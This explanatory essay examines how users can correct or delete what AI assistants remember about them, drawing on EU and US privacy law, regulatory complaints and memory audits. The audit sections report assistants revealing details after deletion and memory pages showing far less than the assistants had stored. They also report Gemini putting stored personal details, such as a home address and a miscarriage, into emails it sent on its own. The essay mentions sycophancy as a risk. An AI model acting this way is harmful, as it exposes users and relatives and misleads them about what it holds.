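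False claims about the world are the most dangerous case. If a user insists that amoxicillin isn't a penicillin, a check that forced the assistant to agree would be much worse than forgetting what she said. Preventing agents from saving such claims has so far helped only modestly. TellOnce sensibly instructs agents not to treat learned rules as factual evidence. A designer could go further by using enforced checks only for preferences and storing facts about the user as dated notes that the user can edit. Claims about the world should stay attributed to the person who made them, so that the assistant can still disagree.

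## What is owed to users and to other people affected

Users already have a legal right to some of what they want from a correction. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A person can ask a company for a copy of her data and, if it didn't come from her, for whatever the company knows about its source. She can require the company to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. She can also require it to erase her data on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data. If a computer makes a decision without human involvement that has legal or similarly serious effects on her, she can contest it. The company normally has a month to respond.

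How much these rights achieve depends on the form in which the company holds the information.

| What the company holds | Access | Rectification | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved memory, such as "User is vegetarian" | The company can copy it out | The company or the user can edit the line | Either can delete the line, though old chats may supply it again |
| An inferred trait, such as "User fears failure" | The right covers it, but the memory page may leave it out | The user may struggle to prove it wrong | The system may infer it again from the same chats |
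| A fact held in a model's weights | The company has no index of people to search | The company may have to retrain the model or filter its answers | The company faces the same difficulty as with rectification |

### Saved memories and inferred traits

A saved memory is the easy case. If it is true but incomplete, like the note about the student whose conference is paying for her hotel, the GDPR lets her add a statement to complete it. If she disputes a note, she can also make the company stop using it while checking it.

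Before a user can correct the notes an assistant keeps about her, she has to know what they contain, and this may now be harder for ChatGPT users. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) report that, as far as they can tell, ChatGPT's current data export no longer contains memory entries. A user who wants them may have to make a formal request.

Inferred traits count as personal data too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, even though they were opinions. If an assistant has noted that a user fears failure, she can therefore ask to see the note. Proving it inaccurate is harder, because there is no official record to check it against, and the company could reply that the note accurately records what its system inferred.

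The Court has since limited how much proof record keepers can demand. In *Deldits* (March 2025), Hungary's asylum authority had registered a refugee as female, and he asked it to record him as male. The Court held that the authority had to correct inaccurate data and could ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery. A company that demanded documents before correcting its record of a user's diet would have a weak case.

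The main ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data. It suggested that a company could do this by explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is close to the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may go further and entitle people to query the model with other inputs and submit evidence it didn't use, but this is not settled law.

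These last rights apply only to automated decisions with serious effects, so they don't cover a recipe. The Court ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the rights could also cover a profile written by an assistant if a lender used it the same way.

### False statements that come from the model

Facts stored in a model's weights have caused most of the legal trouble so far. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identifies as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that he had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and that, according to noyb, OpenAI refused because correction was not possible.

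A second complaint, to Norway's regulator in March 2025, concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a murderer. OpenAI updated the model, and the claim stopped appearing. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb argued that the false information might still be in the training data, and asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete it and train the model further. Users of memory features more often have the opposite problem, where the stored record is corrected but the assistant's behavior doesn't change.

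No decision on either complaint appears to be public. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes one such case in its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025). In June 2023, someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI eventually explained that its training data has no index of people. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It searched for the person's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to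 train on content from their account.

The regulator asked whether the complainant was satisfied, got no reply and treated the complaint as settled. That outcome doesn't show whether OpenAI's answer met its legal duties. The promise also covered only future models. Britain's regulator has warned in draft guidance that correcting or erasing data in a model "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it, according to *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of commercial assistants (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026).

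Regulators have not fully settled whether a model's weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that regulators must decide this case by case. The question matters less when ChatGPT makes a false statement about a named man, because that statement is personal data wherever it came from.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

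The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions made with the help of high-risk AI, including the AI's role. The right applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include some in hiring, education and access to essential services. The organization that used the system, such as an employer, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

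This right, set out in Article 86, has applied since August 2, 2026. But in June the EU agreed to postpone many of the Act's rules. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) moves the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027, and does not amend Article 86. Someone could invoke the right today, but an employer could answer that no system formally counts as high-risk yet. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, relying on Article 86 before December 2027 would be unwise.

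Even then, the right to an explanation won't help with most corrections. It applies only to high-risk systems, which do not include a chatbot that plans dinners, and it doesn't entitle anyone to a different decision.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, taking into account what the information is and why the business uses it. The business must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to comply. Under the Act, personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics. Since 2025, it can also include information inside an AI system that can output it. California users therefore have a decent claim to correct a memory summary, though it remains unclear what effort is reasonable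 for a fact held in a model's weights.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

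Colorado's law covers technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. Consumers can request the personal data that the technology used and have factual errors corrected, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. After an adverse decision, they can also ask for meaningful human review. Companies don't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores, according to the training provider CITI Program. So a Coloradan could correct a record that they earn $30,000, but not a prediction that they are likely to miss payments, even if the prediction was based on the wrong income. They would need the human review to have the prediction reconsidered.

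The law does not cover tools that companies use only to summarize, organize, translate or draft, according to the trade publication PPC Land. That probably excludes much of what people do with assistants. The privacy group EPIC adds that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so consumers can complain if a company ignores their correction but cannot sue under the law.

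### A corrected record and the same old lentils

All these laws regulate information about people, but an assistant's behavior is only partly information about people. Suppose our former vegetarian corrects the assistant's memory of her to "eats meat", but the assistant keeps suggesting lentils. If it writes "As a vegetarian, you'll love this", it has made a false statement about her, and the GDPR's duty of accuracy plausibly applies. If it simply suggests the lentils, there is no inaccurate data to rectify, because her record is already correct and the recipe isn't a claim about her.

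The gap in data protection law is wider for instructions. If a user asks for short answers and the company stores "prefers short answers", its data about her is accurate even if the assistant keeps giving long ones, so the law offers her little help. The studies of stored corrections repeatedly found this kind of failure.

Consumer law might protect users better. EU rules require a digital service to do what the seller said it would, so a company that advertised that corrections take effect could be liable if they didn't. But a user would have to show that the assistant had failed often enough to break that promise. That would take repeated testing, which few people will do for something as minor as a recipe.

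Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning that deleted information can no longer be retrieved or used in answers and actions. They also want regulators to make companies disclose everything about a user that can influence the assistant's later behavior. A similar standard for correction could treat a company as compliant only once its assistant has stopped acting on the old fact. Because assistants are partly random, the rule would need to specify a success rate and a test, as regulators already accept for other products that sometimes fail.

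### What users can see and delete

The FORGETMENOT audit gives some idea of how far today's assistants are from that standard. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal details, and had them mention those details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. They chose unusual details that an assistant was unlikely to guess.

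The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. They looked for the details on the memory page and asked the assistants about each one. ChatGPT's page showed 39.8% of the details, but the full set of checks found evidence that it had stored 80.7%. Claude's page was much closer to complete, showing 25.3% when 31.3% were stored. Gemini had stored 33.7% and Copilot 39.8%, but neither showed any on a page. Google has since added a memory summary for some users, so the Gemini result may be out of date.

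Next they deleted the saved memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. They repeated the experiment with accounts that had received the details in pasted text containing phrases like "remember this". The table gives the share of answers to direct questions that revealed the detail:

| Assistant | Ordinary chats: memory kept | Ordinary chats: all deleted | Pasted "remember" text: memory kept | Pasted "remember" text: all deleted |
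|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

After ordinary chats, deleting everything barely changed what Copilot revealed. ChatGPT still revealed details such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and an estrangement from parents.

However, the researchers waited only two days, and OpenAI allows up to 30 for some deletions, so part of what they found may have disappeared later. Copilot's results fit this explanation, because the accounts that had stored more revealed far less after deletion, as if deletion had finished only for them. If chats also took time to disappear, some of the details that seemed to be hidden in memory may have come from those chats. The audit used only two invented people per assistant, so the exact percentages shouldn't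 be relied on much. It is still good evidence of what a user can expect two days after she presses delete, when she would see nothing on her screen to show that the deletion was unfinished.

### Health details in ChatGPT's memory

Zaman and Hoque analyzed 7,051 saved memories from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where many people turn to ChatGPT because doctors are scarce or expensive. The participants had donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. Only 4.64% of the memories followed a request to remember something, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found. The newer figure is stronger evidence in one respect, because the search covered phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English and allowed for typing errors.

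The headline figure, that 41% of the memories contained health information, comes from a language model's labels. The same model scored 82% of all the memories as carrying no privacy risk, which it was supposed to do only when there was no personal health data, so the two results contradict each other. Most of the memories labeled as health information recorded an age, gender or occupation. The model classed only 515 memories, or about 7%, as symptoms, stigmatized conditions, names of clinics or doctors, or patient identifiers.

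Seven percent is still a lot of people's medical information. One memory recorded treatment for opioid addiction, and another recorded a cough and a mild fever as something the user "experiences", without indicating that they might be temporary. The researchers replaced identifying details in these examples. OpenAI stated in an earlier version of its help page that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted.

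In Zaman and Hoque's data, high-risk material made up 3.6% of both the conversations and the memories, which doesn't support their claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest details. The more convincing worry is that a note about a cough that lasted a week can influence answers for years. The study examined the older saved memories, so its results may not hold for the background summary that has since replaced them by default.

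### The case for a working channel

The law leaves a good deal of this to the companies' discretion. There is a moral argument that they owe users more than the law requires:

1. The provider controls how its assistant stores a correction and acts on it.
2. The user bears the result when the correction fails.
3. The provider tells the user that she is in control, and she relies on this.
4. Someone who invites others to rely on a control that only they can make work should either make it work or say plainly that it doesn't.

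So the provider owes its users a channel for correction that works, or a plain statement that it does not.

Providers have most of the control over how a correction takes effect, but not all of it. Users choose how to word their corrections, and those who run an open-source agent like OpenClaw can open the memory files themselves. But a ChatGPT user cannot decide how the system merges her note with an old one, or make the model give it more weight. It is also mostly true that users bear the result. If a correction fails, the company may lose a subscriber, while a user who asked for no nuts may get a recipe that contains them.

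The claim about what users are told is easier to dispute. Zaman and Hoque report that in early 2026 OpenAI wrote on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". OpenAI also disclosed there that ChatGPT may save details without being asked, so it could answer that "control" meant only the ability to view and delete notes. That is a fair reading, but a user who deletes a note about her diagnosis and expects to hear no more about it probably understands the sentence differently. In Zaman and Hoque's trials, the notice that ChatGPT had updated its memory didn't always appear.

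The argument depends on the moral principle in its fourth step, which we can test with an example. Suppose a bank's app has a "Stop payment" button that works three times in four. A customer who knows this will press it and then phone the bank, while one who doesn't will rely on the button alone. The bank has wronged the second customer, even if it could not have built a better button, because it withheld the one fact she needed to protect herself.

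A warning about failed corrections has to be specific enough for users to act on. A user deciding whether to check her allergy note again next week needs a statement like "In our tests, the assistant followed preferences like this 71% of the time," rather than "ChatGPT can make mistakes." OpenAI already has the 71% figure. A warning may be enough for recipes, where users can easily notice or tolerate a failure. For allergies and medication, a company that knows its corrections often fail should fix them or keep the assistant from relying on memory.

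### Three objections

Users who dislike all this can switch memory off, and people who can easily leave have less to complain about if they stay, particularly when the service is free and the complaint is trivial. But switching memory off doesn't correct the errors in it, and the FORGETMENOT results suggest that clearing it may not take effect promptly. Switching it off also doesn't help Holmen, whose problem didn't come from anyone's memory settings.

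No company can make corrections perfectly reliable, so companies don't owe users that. But a company that can't make a correction last can still say so. OpenAI did this in the Irish case, when it told the complainant that its search would not find every mention of them. That answer was honest and useful, but OpenAI gave it to only one person, more than 16 months after the original request and after a regulator had intervened. OpenAI could have put the same information on a help page.

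The most serious objection is that an assistant that accepts every correction will become sycophantic. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 30 experts, lists sycophancy among the harms for which someone should be accountable. But the provider has to defer to the user only on her preferences and, usually, on facts about her own life. When she disputes a claim about the world, it has to consider her correction and explain its response, but it doesn't have to agree.

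Some corrections are harder to classify because they also make claims about other people. If a user says, "My sister is manipulative, and the argument was her fault," deferring to the user seems natural because the statement is partly a fact about the user's own life. But an assistant that stored the correction faithfully and applied it every time would consistently exclude the sister's side of the story.

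### A relative in someone else's memory

The sister never signed up for the assistant. She probably doesn't know the note exists, and she has no memory page to open. Many such notes are harmless. Priya is unlikely to mind that her friend's assistant knows she is vegetarian, and she gets a better dinner because of it. But a note that a user's brother is an alcoholic could harm him, especially if it is false.

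No one knows how many notes of this kind exist. The health audit can't be used to count them, because Zaman and Hoque told their model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. An assistant that made the same assumption would wrong both a mother and her daughter by keeping the mother's illness on file and attributing it to the daughter.

A relative in the EU has much the same legal rights as the user, but in practice they are close to useless. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so the user may tell her assistant about her family, but the exemption does not cover the company. A company that receives someone's data from another person must normally inform the person the data is about. There is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would surely rely on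 it. If the relative asked anyway, the company would have to search strangers' private notes for the relative's name and work out which mentions referred to the relative and which to someone else with the same name.

There is also a good reason not to make such requests easy. Suppose a woman asks her assistant how to leave a violent husband, and he then asks the company for every note that mentions him. Even a reply that the company has notes but can't show them to him could put her in danger. The GDPR partly accounts for this problem, since the right to a copy of one's data must not harm the rights of others.

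Whether the user's or the relative's claim should win depends mostly on how the note is used. While it stays in a private conversation, it is a bit like a diary, and the user's privacy should come first even if the note is unfair. Once the assistant uses it to make a decision about the relative, or sends it to someone else, the relative has a much stronger claim to see and dispute it.

Providers can protect relatives in the meantime without revealing anything to them. They can keep other people's health and sex lives out of memory unless the user asks the assistant to remember them, record such claims as the user's ("User says her brother drinks too much"), and let them expire. When a user corrects a note about her brother, the correction should work as well as one about herself. Asking her to correct it may be his only option for now, and he can do that only if he knows about the note and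 is on speaking terms with her.

### Clients, and people who receive an agent's messages

A client is in a better position, because the person using the assistant is acting professionally. Suppose a financial adviser's assistant mixes up two clients and records that a cautious retiree is comfortable with high risk. The retiree then gets bad advice based on a note she has never seen. In the EU, she can ask the adviser's firm for her data and have it corrected, because the household exemption doesn't apply to the firm.

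But the firm may be unable to comply if its assistant stores more than it shows. Jenkins and colleagues argue that oversight is real only if the person responsible can intervene, can find out what happened, and has both the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An adviser who can't see the note can't find out what happened. A professional who can't inspect an assistant's notes about clients therefore probably shouldn't use its memory for their affairs. The client's claim also outweighs the adviser's privacy here, since the note is about her money and the adviser has little private interest in it.

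The recipient of an agent's message has the least information for judging whether it is accurate. If an agent finds a tenant's old plan in its stored memory and tells her landlord that she is leaving in June, he may let the flat to someone else. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to inform people when they are interacting directly with an AI, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. It is less clear whether a single email sent on a user's behalf counts as direct interaction. Even if it does, the landlord would learn only that an AI wrote the message, not that it relied on an old note.

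Assistants can also send out personal information that should have stayed in the user's account. In the FORGETMENOT audit, Gemini was the only assistant that sent emails by itself, so Jarin and colleagues tested whether it would include stored details that the user had not mentioned in that conversation. It did so in 31.9% of cases, and 71% of the details appeared in at least one email. They included a home address, a miscarriage, family members' names and a mother's maiden name. The prompts were designed to draw out such details, so ordinary emails should leak less. The agent should show the user any stored personal detail before sending it, which would protect relatives as well as the user because the emails contained information about both.

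When a message is wrong, the recipient needs someone to tell. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent may combine a model, tools, memory and other software from several organizations, so it can be hard to tell who is accountable. They also note that the logs needed to trace a mistake can themselves invade people's privacy. The landlord needs no logs, only a message that names the tenant and gives him a way to reach her without going through the agent. She can then check the note and tell him whether she is leaving, without showing him anything else in the agent's memory.
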